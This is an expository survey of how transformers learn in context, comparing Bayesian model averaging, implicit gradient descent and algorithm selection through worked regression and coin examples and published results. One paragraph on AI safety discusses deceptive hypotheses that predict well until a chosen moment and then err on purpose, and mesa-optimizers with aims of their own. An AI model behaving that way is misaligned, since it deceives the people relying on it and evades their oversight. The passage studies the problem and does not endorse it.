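# Gradient descent, algorithm selection or Bayesian averaging: three explanations of in-context learning

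## In-context learning and the three explanations offered for it

In-context learning occurs when a neural network gets better at a task from examples in its prompt, while its weights stay fixed. It is best known in large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave it its current name in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which presented GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters. Their prompts typically contained 10 to 100 worked examples of a task, followed by one unsolved case. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

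Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate the effect with a very short prompt:

> maison → house, chat → cat, chien →

A model like GPT-3 continues with "dog", although the prompt contains no instruction to translate and no mention of French. Ordinary training would teach a network this task by adjusting its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Here the weights don't change. The examples affect only the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes from the prompt, and their effect is gone when the next prompt begins. Brown and colleagues chose their terms to leave open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one it saw in training.

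Most of the research concerns the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 96 of them in the largest GPT-3. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. In the attention step, each position in the text receives a weighted sum of information from itself and the positions before it, with more weight on positions whose vectors match its own by criteria learned in training. The feed-forward step then transforms each position's vector separately, so "maison → house" can influence what comes after "chien →" only through attention. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass, and in-context learning has to happen within it.

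### A test problem with a known best answer

Nobody can write down the best possible continuation of an ordinary piece of text, which makes language a poor place to compare theories of learning. Garg and colleagues replaced the words with numbers. In the version most later work uses, the prompt lists pairs (x, y) that follow the rule

y = w·x + noise

Here x is a list of d numbers, w is a list of d coefficients, and w·x multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The noise comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². After the last pair, the prompt gives a new x, and the network must predict its y. The experimenter draws a new w for every prompt, usually from a normal distribution centred on zero, so the network cannot succeed by storing one w in its weights and must get information about w from the pairs. With d = 1, a prompt might contain the pairs (1, 1.8)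 and (2, 3.9) and then the input 3. The pairs suggest a w near 2 and an answer near 6.

In the original experiment there was no noise and d was 20. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer only on such prompts. It had 9.5 million parameters, far fewer than a typical language model. They compared it with least squares, the standard method of choosing the w that minimizes the sum of squared errors. Least squares is optimal here and reaches zero error once the prompt holds 20 pairs. The transformer's squared error, divided by d, was 0.02 at 20 pairs and 0.0006 at 40.

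Memorizing its training problems would not explain the network's accuracy. It was trained on about 32 million different values of w, but an oracle that picked the closest of these for each new prompt would still have had an error of around 0.2. The network had learned some procedure that works for values of w outside its training data. The three explanations differ on what that procedure is.

### Hypotheses, weights and log loss

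A hypothesis here is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next observation given what came before. Each candidate value of w in the regression problem is a hypothesis, under which y follows a normal distribution around w·x. In the translation prompt, "this is a list of French words with their English equivalents" is a hypothesis that assigns a high probability to "dog".

The prior weight of a hypothesis, P(h), is the share of belief it has before any of the context is seen. Its posterior weight, P(h | c), is its share after the context c, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

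P(h | c) = P(h) × P(c | h) / Σ P(g) × P(c | g), with the sum running over all hypotheses g

The factor P(c | h) is the probability that h gave to the context, and the division rescales the results so that all posterior weights sum to one. (These weights are shares of belief and have nothing to do with the network's weights or with the coefficients w.)

In the one-dimensional prompt above, suppose only w = 1 and w = 2 are possible, each with prior weight one half, and the noise variance is 1. After the pair (1, 1.8), the posterior weights are about 0.43 and 0.57. The pair (2, 3.9) fits w = 1 much worse, so the weights become 0.11 and 0.89. For the new input 3, the two hypotheses predict 3 and 6, and their posterior-weighted average is 5.67.

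Log loss measures how well a hypothesis or a network predicts, as minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a log loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Because the logarithm turns products into sums, P(c | h) equals e raised to minus the total log loss of h over the context. If one hypothesis has a total 5 higher than another's, the context lowers its probability relative to the other by a factor of about 150. Language models are trained directly on log loss. The regression experiments use squared error, which is the log loss of a normal distribution with fixed variance, up to constants.

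### The three accounts

**Bayesian model averaging** averages the predictions of all hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior probability. The resulting predictor is called a mixture. On this account, a trained network behaves like a mixture over the kinds of text or task in its training data. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt that states Albert Einstein's and Mahatma Gandhi's nationalities and then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. The first two examples raise the posterior weight of "name followed by nationality", which makes "Polish" the likely next word.

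In the **implicit gradient descent** explanation, the layers carry out optimization steps on a small model held in the activations. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, repeatedly moves a model's parameters a short way in the direction that most reduces its error. In the regression problem, the small model would be an estimate of w that starts near zero and improves as the prompt passes through the layers. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that a single simplified attention layer can reproduce one such step exactly, and then proposed this explanation as an explicit hypothesis.

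In the **algorithm selection** account, the network holds several learning procedures and uses the context to choose among them. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, showed that one transformer can come close to the best possible error on both low-noise and high-noise regression prompts, which call for different settings of the standard method. The extreme case is hard selection, which uses only the best-scoring hypothesis or algorithm to make the prediction. With the two hypotheses in the worked example, hard selection would give 6, while the mixture gives 5.67.

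### Function, mechanism and origin

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "explanation", which covers at least three questions. The first is which output the network gives for each possible prompt (its function). The second is which internal steps produce that output (its mechanism). The third is why training led to that function and mechanism when many others were possible (their origin).

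Cognitive science has long made a similar division. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels: the problem a system solves and its ideal solution, the algorithm that approximates that solution, and the physical parts that run the algorithm. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to language models. Marr's top level combines what a system computes with part of the reason it computes it. Separating the two helps in studying in-context learning, because a network may or may not compute the ideal solution, and either outcome needs an explanation.

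The regression problem shows why function does not settle mechanism. Suppose w comes from a normal distribution with variance τ² in each coordinate. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is then the average over all values of w, each counted by its posterior weight, and this average has a short formula. One estimates w as

ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, with λ = σ²/τ²

and predicts ŵ·x, where X is the table of inputs in the prompt, y the column of outputs and I the identity matrix. Statisticians know the method as ridge regression: least squares with a penalty, of strength λ, on large coefficients. A network could arrive at these numbers by inverting the matrix, by revising an exact solution one example at a time, or by running gradient descent on the penalized error until it stops improving. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*,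 proved that a few transformer layers can carry out a step of gradient descent, and also that a few layers can carry out an exact one-example revision. A finding that a network's outputs match ridge regression is therefore good evidence about function and weak evidence about mechanism. Knowing the mechanism in outline does not fix the function either, since one step of gradient descent and a hundred steps give different predictions.

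Claims about the origin of in-context learning need their own evidence. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle that neither function nor mechanism resolves. A network trained on a limited set of tasks would almost always do better in training by memorizing them, yet under some conditions it first learns a rule that also handles new tasks. The paper explains this by a trade-off between how well a strategy predicts and how complex it is. That training rewards good prediction, and that Bayesian prediction is optimal, does not by itself show that trained networks are Bayesian. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* reports Gabriel Poesia's objection to this kind of inference: even if a Bayesian predictor achieves the optimal error rate, another model with that error rate need not behave like it. The objection is sound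 where the score counts only whether the top guess is right, because two models can agree on every top guess and still assign very different probabilities. It is weaker against log loss, which depends on the probabilities, but the inference still requires that the network has actually reached the optimum on the prompts in question.

The explanations began as answers to different questions. Xie and colleagues asked how a model could come to learn from examples when nobody had trained it to do so. They proposed that documents have a lasting theme, that predicting a document well requires inferring its theme, and that the same inference then works on a prompt. Their analysis assumes that the network fits its training data perfectly, so it derives the function the network computes without describing its layers. Akyürek and colleagues asked how networks learn in context, and contrasted this with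 earlier work on what they can learn. Von Oswald and colleagues also made a claim about the mechanism, but they expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process. Bai and colleagues asked what transformers can do beyond running one simple algorithm, and answered with constructions that show what is possible and with experiments on outputs.

The three explanations partly answer different questions, so they conflict less than they appear to. A network could compute a Bayesian average by taking gradient steps, and could have learned to do so because its training data consisted of many tasks. But the explanations do compete where they imply different outputs, and recent work has moved towards such cases. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) objects that proofs of what transformers can implement do not test whether the numbers they compute match Bayesian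 inference, or whether they choose among competing classes of hypothesis. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) calls implicit optimization the dominant theoretical narrative and contrasts it with inference. It derives a lower long-run error for a Bayesian predictor than for one that fits a model by minimizing its error on the examples, so the contrast is substantive. However, the paper studies selective state space models rather than transformers, and their forward pass does not readily break down into gradient steps.

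The answer matters for AI safety because of deceptive hypotheses, which predict as well as the true hypothesis until a chosen moment and then err on purpose. In a Bayesian mixture, a theorem limits the damage such a hypothesis can do, provided that the true hypothesis is among those considered and has positive prior weight. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved guarantees of this kind for a learner that imitates a human demonstrator, keeps posterior weights over candidate models of that person, and defers to the demonstrator when the leading candidates disagree. The post that announced the result, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, offers it as a starting point for dealing with mesa-optimizers, which are optimizers that arise inside a trained system and may pursue aims of their own. It is unclear whether a trained network is the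 kind of mixture the theorem requires. One commenter on the post suspected it is not, arguing that searching for a good neural network resembles searching for the single most probable hypothesis, and that efficient algorithms will probably run one hypothesis most of the time.

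## Averaging over hypotheses: the Bayesian account

Bayesian model averaging predicts the next observation x after a context c with the formula

P(x | c) = Σ P(h | c) × P(x | h, c), with the sum running over all hypotheses h

Here P(x | h, c) is the probability that h assigns to x. When the hypotheses form a continuum, as the values of w do in regression, an integral replaces the sum. Statisticians call the result the posterior predictive distribution.

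Suppose one coin lands heads 80% of the time, another lands heads 20% of the time, and each is equally likely to be in use. After one toss that comes up heads, the coins have posterior weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on the next toss. If instead every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any tosses, the integral for the probability of heads on the next toss simplifies to the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of tosses so far plus two.

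*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives a formula for the same predictions that doesn't use posterior weights. Let M(c) = Σ P(h) × P(c | h) be the probability that the mixture assigns to a whole sequence c. The predicted probability that x comes next is then M(c followed by x) / M(c). A system can therefore make exact Bayesian predictions without computing posterior weights.

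### Why training should produce a mixture

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, argued that ordinary training leads a network with memory to predict like a mixture. Their argument predates GPT-3, and most later versions of the Bayesian account rely on it. It has four premises:

1. The training sequences come from a two-step process: chance draws a hypothesis from a prior, and the hypothesis then generates the sequence.
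2. Training minimizes the expected log loss on such sequences.
3. The posterior predictive distribution is the only predictor with the lowest possible expected log loss.
4. The trained network comes close to that minimum.

Premise 3 is a theorem, and its proof is short. Take all the training sequences that begin with a context c. Let p(x) be the probability that x comes next in them, and q(x) the probability that the network gives to x. The network's expected log loss at this point is

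−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of p, which no predictor can remove. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between p and q, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the network's probabilities equal p. This p is the posterior predictive distribution because, by Bayes' rule, hypothesis h generated a share P(h | c) of the sequences that begin with c, and it continues them with x at the rate P(x | h, c).

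With the two coins, the entropy of the next flip after one head is 0.627. A network that used only the likelier coin would give heads a probability of 0.8 and have an average log loss of 0.667. The difference of 0.040 is the KL divergence between the Bayesian prediction and the network's. Hard selection therefore has a higher log loss than averaging, but the gap becomes negligible once the context makes clear which coin is being flipped.

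Training doesn't require labels for which hypothesis generated each sequence. Ortega and colleagues point out that the loss depends only on the sequences, so training on many of them implicitly averages over the hypotheses. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) call a transformer trained on such two-step data "Bayes-filtered".

### Where the premises can fail

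Researchers choose the prior in an artificial experiment, but nobody knows the prior behind internet text, or even which hypotheses it covers. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) observe in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* that training defines the hidden variable only implicitly and fixes the prior in the network's weights, where a user cannot adjust it directly.

A deeper problem is that any distribution over documents is trivially a mixture, because one can treat the whole distribution as a single hypothesis. The proof still holds in that case, but it shows only that a well-trained language model predicts text well. The Bayesian account needs a particular set of hypotheses to explain more than that. De Finetti's theorem supplies one for infinite sequences of data whose order carries no information. Such data behave as if a hypothesis were drawn at random and each observation were then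 generated from it independently. The theorem does not cover prose, where order carries information. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, add that the data must be fresh draws from a stable class of sources, since otherwise there is no Bayesian predictor for the network to imitate.

Even in a controlled experiment, the prior in premise 1 may not be the full distribution from which the experimenters drew the tasks. If training reuses a finite set of tasks, the prior covers only those tasks. The memorizing predictor, which is the Bayesian predictor with exactly that prior, then has the lowest loss. If a network instead matches the generalizing predictor, whose prior is the full distribution, its outputs are still Bayesian, but the loss-minimizer argument cannot explain them.

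Real training also minimizes the loss on a finite data set, not the expected loss. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) shows that the loss on a finite set is lowest for a predictor that reproduces the frequencies of the training sequences. A network that reached this minimum would have memorized its training data. A network will end up near the posterior predictive distribution only if there is so much data that the two predictors nearly coincide, or if something stops it from memorizing. The argument also does not cover the later stages of training, in which chatbots are rewarded for good answers.

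Premise 4 requires a network expressive enough to represent the Bayesian predictor and training that fully converges, as *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) explains. Neither condition holds exactly. Even the coin predictor has to keep counts that grow with the sequence, and a finite network has limited storage. Feder and Urbanke nevertheless trained transformers that came within 0.01 bits per token of the exact predictor on some fairly complex artificial sources.

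The most important gap for in-context learning concerns unusual prompts. The expected loss weights each context by how often it occurs in training. If a context never occurs, the network's predictions after it don't affect the loss, and if it occurs once in a billion sequences, even a large error there hardly changes the average. Ortega and colleagues note that accuracy on such inputs depends on how well the network generalizes, especially when the input is longer than any training sequence.

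The evidence on such inputs is mixed. Aswadi and colleagues trained a transformer on regression prompts with only eight different values of w and then tested it on a new value. The beliefs they inferred from its outputs matched neither the memorizing nor the generalizing predictor, though they could not rule out that their method had failed. Feder and Urbanke scrambled the token labels of an artificial source without retraining the network, which then did about as badly as the exact Bayesian predictor. After 1,024 tokens, the network's loss was 2.309 bits per token higher than that of a predictor that knew the source, and the Bayesian predictor's was 2.299 higher.

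### Prompts as unlikely documents

A prompt made of worked examples is unlike most of the text a language model is trained on, and Xie and colleagues built their theory around this mismatch. In their model, the hypothesis is a document's concept, meaning the theme that lasts throughout it. Each concept defines a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits a token from each. The next state depends only on the current one, with probabilities set by the concept.

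A biography, for example, might usually go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A prompt that lists people and their nationalities jumps from a nationality to an unrelated name, which a biography would rarely do. The transitions between examples can therefore count as evidence against the right concept, even though the text within each example supports it.

The proof compares the right concept, θ*, with each rival θ. After n examples, the rival's weight relative to that of θ* is its relative prior weight multiplied by e^(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example:

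r = (1/n) × log [P(prompt | θ) / P(prompt | θ*)]

If r settles at a negative number, the rival's relative weight shrinks exponentially. The distinguishability condition ensures that it does. For examples of k tokens, it requires of every rival that

KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε_start + ε_delim

Each KL term measures how badly the rival predicts the token at that position in an example. The terms on the right bound the misleading evidence from the artificial start of each example and from the separator between examples. Longer examples add only to the left side.

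If the condition holds, then as the number of examples goes to infinity, the exact predictor's top answer becomes the one most likely under the process that generated the prompt, which gives the lowest possible error rate. Rival hypotheses too close to θ* to satisfy the condition make similar predictions to it. For that case, Xie and colleagues prove, under further assumptions, that the excess error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k.

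Besides a perfectly trained network, the theorem requires realizability, meaning that the prior must include the right concept. It also covers only the top answer, not the probabilities assigned to each option. In the limit of infinitely many examples, a single concept holds all the posterior weight, so model averaging and hard selection give the same answer. Xie and colleagues describe the process as "selecting" the concept through averaging. Their theorem therefore supports inference about a hidden concept, but it does not show whether that inference works by averaging or by selection.

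They also tested the idea on a synthetic data set with five concepts and 1,000 training documents. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time, became more accurate as the prompts contained more and longer examples. Extra examples did not help when the training data contained only one concept. A transformer also failed on prompts from five concepts absent from training, as expected of a mixture over the original five. This is consistent with the success of Garg and colleagues' network on new values of w, because a normal prior covers every possible w.

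Models with similar losses can differ considerably in accuracy on unusual prompts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 16-layer transformer reached a loss of 1.33 on held-out documents and answered 84.7% of the longest prompts correctly. An LSTM had a slightly worse loss, 1.35, but answered 95.8% correctly. If both almost perfectly matched the same Bayesian predictor on these prompts, their accuracy should not differ so much.

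### How far a trained network can be from the mixture

In *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) drop two of these restrictions, the hidden Markov model and the perfect network. In their model, each answer depends on the input, a hidden variable and noise, and the concept governs how the hidden variable changes from one example to the next. A hidden Markov model is a special case. They first show that a perfectly trained network performs Bayesian model averaging over concepts, whatever its architecture. This follows from the rules of probability, since "perfectly trained" means that the network's predictions equal those of the training distribution.

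They then bound the regret, which is the network's average log loss per example minus that of the best single concept, chosen with hindsight. For a perfectly trained network and a prompt with t examples, when the true concept h* is also the best one,

regret ≤ log(1 / P(h*)) / t

The mixture probability M(c) is a sum of positive terms, so it is at least as large as the single term P(h*) × P(c | h*), where h* is the true hypothesis. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of h* by at most log(1 / P(h*)). With 1,000 equally likely concepts, the total excess is at most log(1,000) ≈ 6.9, or 0.14 per example over 50 examples.

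For an imperfect network the bound gains a second term. Apart from constant factors, Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most

β/t + κ × Δ

Here β is an upper limit on log(1 / P(h*)). Δ bounds the average distance between the network's predictions and those of the training distribution, and κ is the largest factor by which any prompt is more common in use than in training. More training data and deeper networks reduce Δ, but a longer prompt does not. The total excess loss of an exact mixture stays below a fixed limit, while the limit for a trained network grows in proportion to prompt length. If people use prompts that have zero probability under the training distribution, no finite κ exists and the bound does not apply.

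Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, a paper at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, study how quickly the network's own error shrinks. In their setting, chance first picks a type of task, such as linear regression, from a finite list, then a particular function of that type, and then the examples. They measure squared error, for which

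total error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the exact Bayesian predictor's. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains even for the exact predictor, and it depends on the prompt but not on the network. The two terms correspond to the KL divergence and the entropy in the log-loss argument.

Their main theorem concerns a network trained on N prompts of p examples each. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, its expected Bayes gap is at most

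m^(−2α/D) + m/(pN) + 1/N

In this formula, m is the number of features the network computes from each example, and D is the number of input dimensions plus one. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, describes how smoothly the Bayesian prediction varies with the examples. More features reduce the first term but enlarge m/(pN), because the network has more to estimate from the same data. Longer training prompts reduce only m/(pN), so reducing the 1/N term requires more prompts, each with a newly drawn task.

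With the best choice of m, the terms that involve m shrink together as (pN)^(−2α/(D+2α)). For α = 1, halving this part of the bound takes four times as much data with one-dimensional inputs, and about 2,900 times as much with the 20-dimensional inputs of the original regression experiment. In high dimensions the theorem alone therefore guarantees little, though the true gap may be far smaller than the bound.

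Wakayama and Suzuki proved the bound for a simplified transformer whose attention gives every example the same weight, and assumed that training finds the best possible parameters. They also trained an ordinary GPT-2-style transformer on a mix of linear and nonlinear regression. A formula that combined pN and N accounted for 91% of the variation in its Bayes gap, while a formula with only N accounted for 3% and one with only p for 2%. These results support the general form of the bound, though not its exact exponents.

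A further theorem, on the posterior variance, shows that if the types of task are different enough, the posterior weight of the wrong types falls exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt. In the experiments, about three examples were often enough to identify the type. The remaining variance comes from the difficulty of the task itself, so a Bayesian average over types soon behaves like an algorithm designed for the right one. The network would then seem to choose an algorithm, although its predictions come from averaging throughout.

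### A weak and a strong reading

The phrase "provably Bayesian" in the paper's title can be read in two ways. On the weak reading, a network is Bayesian if its outputs match the posterior predictive distribution. The strong reading adds a claim about mechanism, that the network represents the hypotheses and their posterior weights and computes its predictions from them. The loss-minimizer argument and the bounds on trained networks concern outputs, so they support only the weak reading.

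The coin with an unknown bias shows how much the readings can differ. Exact Bayesian prediction needs only two counts and a division, and a network that computed just these would contain no list of possible biases. The counts determine the posterior weight of every bias, but the network need not compute those weights. Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM on coin tosses and found that its memory states formed a grid, much like the grid of possible counts of heads and tails. They describe such networks as behaving "as if" they had a probabilistic model.

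An attention layer could do the averaging in principle. For a linear model with normally distributed noise, Zhang and colleagues construct a modified attention step that computes the Bayesian average prediction exactly. They also show that, under restrictive assumptions, ordinary attention matches the modified step up to a constant factor as the prompt grows without limit. These results make a Bayesian mechanism more plausible, but they do not show that training produces one.

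Comparing only average predictions may not even identify which posterior a network's predictions imply. Aswadi and colleagues give an example with two coefficients and a single observation, y = 1 at x = (1, 1). Two priors give the same posterior mean, w = (0.5, 0.5), so their point predictions agree for every input. For the input (1, −1), both predict 0, but the likely values are near 0 under one posterior and on either side of it under the other.

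To solve this, they let the network continue the same prompt many times and estimate the hypothesis from each completed sequence. For a coin, the estimate is the share of heads. The spread of the estimates approximates the posterior implied by the network's outputs, if its continuations meet conditions that are hard to check. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the estimates from a small transformer closely followed the exact posterior. The method is a more demanding test of the weak reading than comparing single predictions. However, it uses only outputs, so it can't settle whether the strong reading is true.

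Evidence for the strong reading has to come from inside the network. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) examines transformers trained on data from a known hidden Markov model. The residual stream is the vector that each position carries from layer to layer. The researchers fitted a linear map that recovers the exact posterior probabilities of the hidden states from this vector. The network therefore encodes these probabilities in an easily readable form, at least for this kind of data. But they concern the current state of one process, whereas the strong reading concerns weights on rival hypotheses. The linear map also shows only that the information is present. To show that the network uses it, researchers would have to alter the encoded probabilities and check that the predictions change as Bayes' rule requires.

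## Simulating the steps of an optimizer: the gradient descent account

On the implicit gradient descent account, a transformer's layers improve a small model step by step. This account covers three increasingly strong claims. The weakest is that some setting of a transformer's weights carries out gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. A stronger claim is that training on regression prompts finds such weights. The strongest is that language models trained on text learn in context this way. We can settle the weakest claim with algebra, but the other two depend on what training produces.

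### One attention layer as one gradient step

Suppose the prompt contains n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a new input x. The small model predicts w·x, and its squared loss over the prompt is

L(w) = (1/2n) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

The gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase, is

∇L(w) = (1/n) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

A step of gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a step size η. If w starts at zero, the term w·xᵢ vanishes and one step gives

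w₁ = (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ

The prediction for the new input is then

w₁·x = (η/n) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

Each example contributes its answer yᵢ, multiplied by how well its input lines up with the new one.

An attention layer computes a sum of the same form. It multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices, fixed in training, to get a key k, a value v and a query q. Linear attention then outputs Σ vᵢ (kᵢ·q), where q is the query of the position that makes the prediction. Standard attention first puts the scores kᵢ·q through a softmax, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one. The derivation leaves that out. If each example position holds the pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the last position holds (x, 0), the terms match as follows:

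| Gradient step | Linear attention |
|---|---|
| New input x | Query q |
| Example input xᵢ | Key kᵢ |
| Scaled answer (η/n) yᵢ | Value vᵢ |

The key and query matrices only have to extract the x part of each vector. The value matrix extracts the y part and multiplies it by η/n. The step size is therefore built into the network's weights and cannot change with the prompt.

The earlier prompt has the pairs (1, 1.8) and (2, 3.9) and the new input 3. The scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, and with η = 0.2 the values are 0.18 and 0.39. Attention outputs 0.18 × 3 + 0.39 × 6 = 2.88. Gradient descent gives the same number, because w₁ = 0.1 × (1.8 × 1 + 3.9 × 2) = 0.96 and 0.96 × 3 = 2.88.

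Least squares would give w = 1.92 and a prediction of 5.76, so one step covers half the distance. A second step needs the errors left by the first, which the layer can compute by subtracting w₁·xᵢ from each yᵢ. This leaves 0.84 and 1.98 at the example positions and −2.88 at the last position. An identical second layer uses these remainders in place of the original yᵢ. It computes 0.1 × (0.84 × 3 + 1.98 × 6) = 1.44, and the last entry becomes −4.32. Reversing the sign gives 4.32, the prediction after two gradient steps.

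Von Oswald and colleagues proved the general version, in which k linear attention layers carry out k steps of gradient descent. This establishes the weakest claim for linear attention, provided that each x shares a position with its y and the layers attend only to the examples.

### What training on regression finds

A transformer that can implement gradient descent could still learn something else in training, so von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on noise-free prompts of ten pairs with ten-dimensional inputs. They compared it with the hand-built layer, set to the best step size they could find. On 10,000 new prompts, the two layers made nearly the same predictions and implied nearly the same w.

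To test whether the two layers also shared a mechanism, the researchers corrected for a difference in scale and averaged the trained weights with the hand-built ones. The resulting layer had the same loss as either original. Both original layers also did much worse on inputs larger than those in training, where a step size tuned to small inputs overshoots. For a single linear layer, these results are strong evidence that the trained and hand-built versions share a mechanism as well as a function.

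Von Oswald and colleagues describe such networks as mesa-optimizers. This one minimizes the squared error of a small regression model on the current prompt, which is far from having aims of its own.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that a gradient step is also the best that such a layer can do. The weights with the lowest expected error carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent:

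w₁ = w₀ − A ∇L(w₀), with w₀ = 0

The matrix A replaces the single step size and allows a different one in each direction. If the inputs are normally distributed with variance sⱼ along direction j, the best step size in that direction is

1 / [((n + 1)/n) × sⱼ + (1/n) × Σ sₖ]

In a long prompt this is close to 1/sⱼ, so the steps are larger in directions where the inputs vary little and the gradient is weak. In a short prompt the second term makes every step smaller, which limits the influence of a few unrepresentative examples. Ahn and colleagues add that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett soon proved that training reaches this optimum, so the middle claim holds for one linear layer trained on regression.

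However, one step is not very accurate. In the original regression experiment, the inputs had 20 dimensions, each with variance 1. The formula then gives a step size of n/(n + 21), and the expected squared error, divided by 20, is 21/(n + 21). After 40 pairs that is 0.34, while Garg and colleagues' transformer had an error of 0.0006, so it cannot have been taking a single gradient step.

The theorems for deeper networks are weaker. For two layers, Ahn and colleagues found the best weights only within a restricted family. For more layers, they showed that preconditioned gradient descent is a stationary point of the training loss, where small changes to the weights don't change the loss to first order. A stationary point may not be the minimum, although the loss at these points was close to zero in their three-layer experiments.

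Akyürek and colleagues trained full transformers, with softmax and feed-forward steps, and found that the best-fitting algorithm changed with depth. On noise-free problems with eight input dimensions, one-layer networks were closer to a single gradient step than to the other methods tested, though the fit was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. When they added noise, large networks followed ridge regression with the Bayesian penalty. The shallow networks suggest that a network too small to compute the Bayesian answer can still learn a recognizable algorithm.

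They also used small auxiliary networks called probes to recover quantities from a trained network's activations. The probes could recover the product Xᵀy from around layer 7 and the least-squares estimate of w from around layer 12. This order suggests that the network first summarizes the examples and then solves for w. But the result does not single out gradient descent, because Xᵀy is the first gradient step from zero, up to scale, and also appears in the exact formula for ridge regression.

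### Faster methods than gradient descent

Plain gradient descent did not describe the deeper networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained. Linear networks with two and five layers generally had lower errors than two and five gradient steps. A variant called GD++ fitted much better. Each step of GD++ updates w and also replaces every input x with (I − γXᵀX)x, where γ is a tuned constant. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so later gradient steps make more even progress across directions.

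The match was less direct for five-layer networks than for a single layer. GD++ needed a separate step size and γ for each layer, ten fitted numbers in all. Averaging the trained and constructed weights with the same simple correction now increased the loss.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, proposed a different algorithm. They trained a 12-layer transformer on Garg and colleagues' task. To see how its answer developed, they fitted a new output step to the activations at each layer and left the rest of the network unchanged. They then compared these predictions with iterative Newton's method, which approximates the inverse of S = XᵀX by repeating

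M ← 2M − MSM

and estimates w as MXᵀy. The method is called second-order because it uses the curvature of the loss, or how fast the gradient changes in each direction. Gradient descent uses only the gradient.

In the two-example prompt, S = 1² + 2² = 5 and Xᵀy = 9.6. Starting from M = 0.1 gives the same prediction as the first gradient step, but the methods soon diverge:

| Prediction | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
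|---|---|---|
| First | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| Second | 4.32 | 4.32 |
| Third | 5.04 | 5.40 |
| Fourth | 5.40 | 5.74 |
| Fifth | 5.58 | 5.76 |

Each gradient step halves the remaining error, while each Newton iteration squares the fraction of the error that remains, taking it from 1/2 to 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/256. Matching k Newton iterations therefore takes about 2ᵏ gradient steps.

Between layers 3 and 9 of the transformer, each layer improved the predictions by about as much as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps needed to match the transformer grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers improved the predictions as much as hundreds of steps.

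Fu and colleagues then made the problem harder for gradient descent. They gave the inputs 100 times as much variance in half of the directions as in the other half, and changed the directions at random from prompt to prompt. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to converge, but the transformer's performance still matched that of about 21 Newton iterations, as it had on the easier data. No fixed preconditioner works for all these prompts, so the transformer must get information about the curvature from the examples in each prompt.

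These results are strong evidence that the network does not take one plain gradient step per layer, but weaker evidence that it uses Newton's method in particular. BFGS, another method that uses curvature, showed a similar pattern, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They also constructed a transformer that carries out k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers, but this construction would allow only four iterations in 12 layers, so the trained network must work differently.

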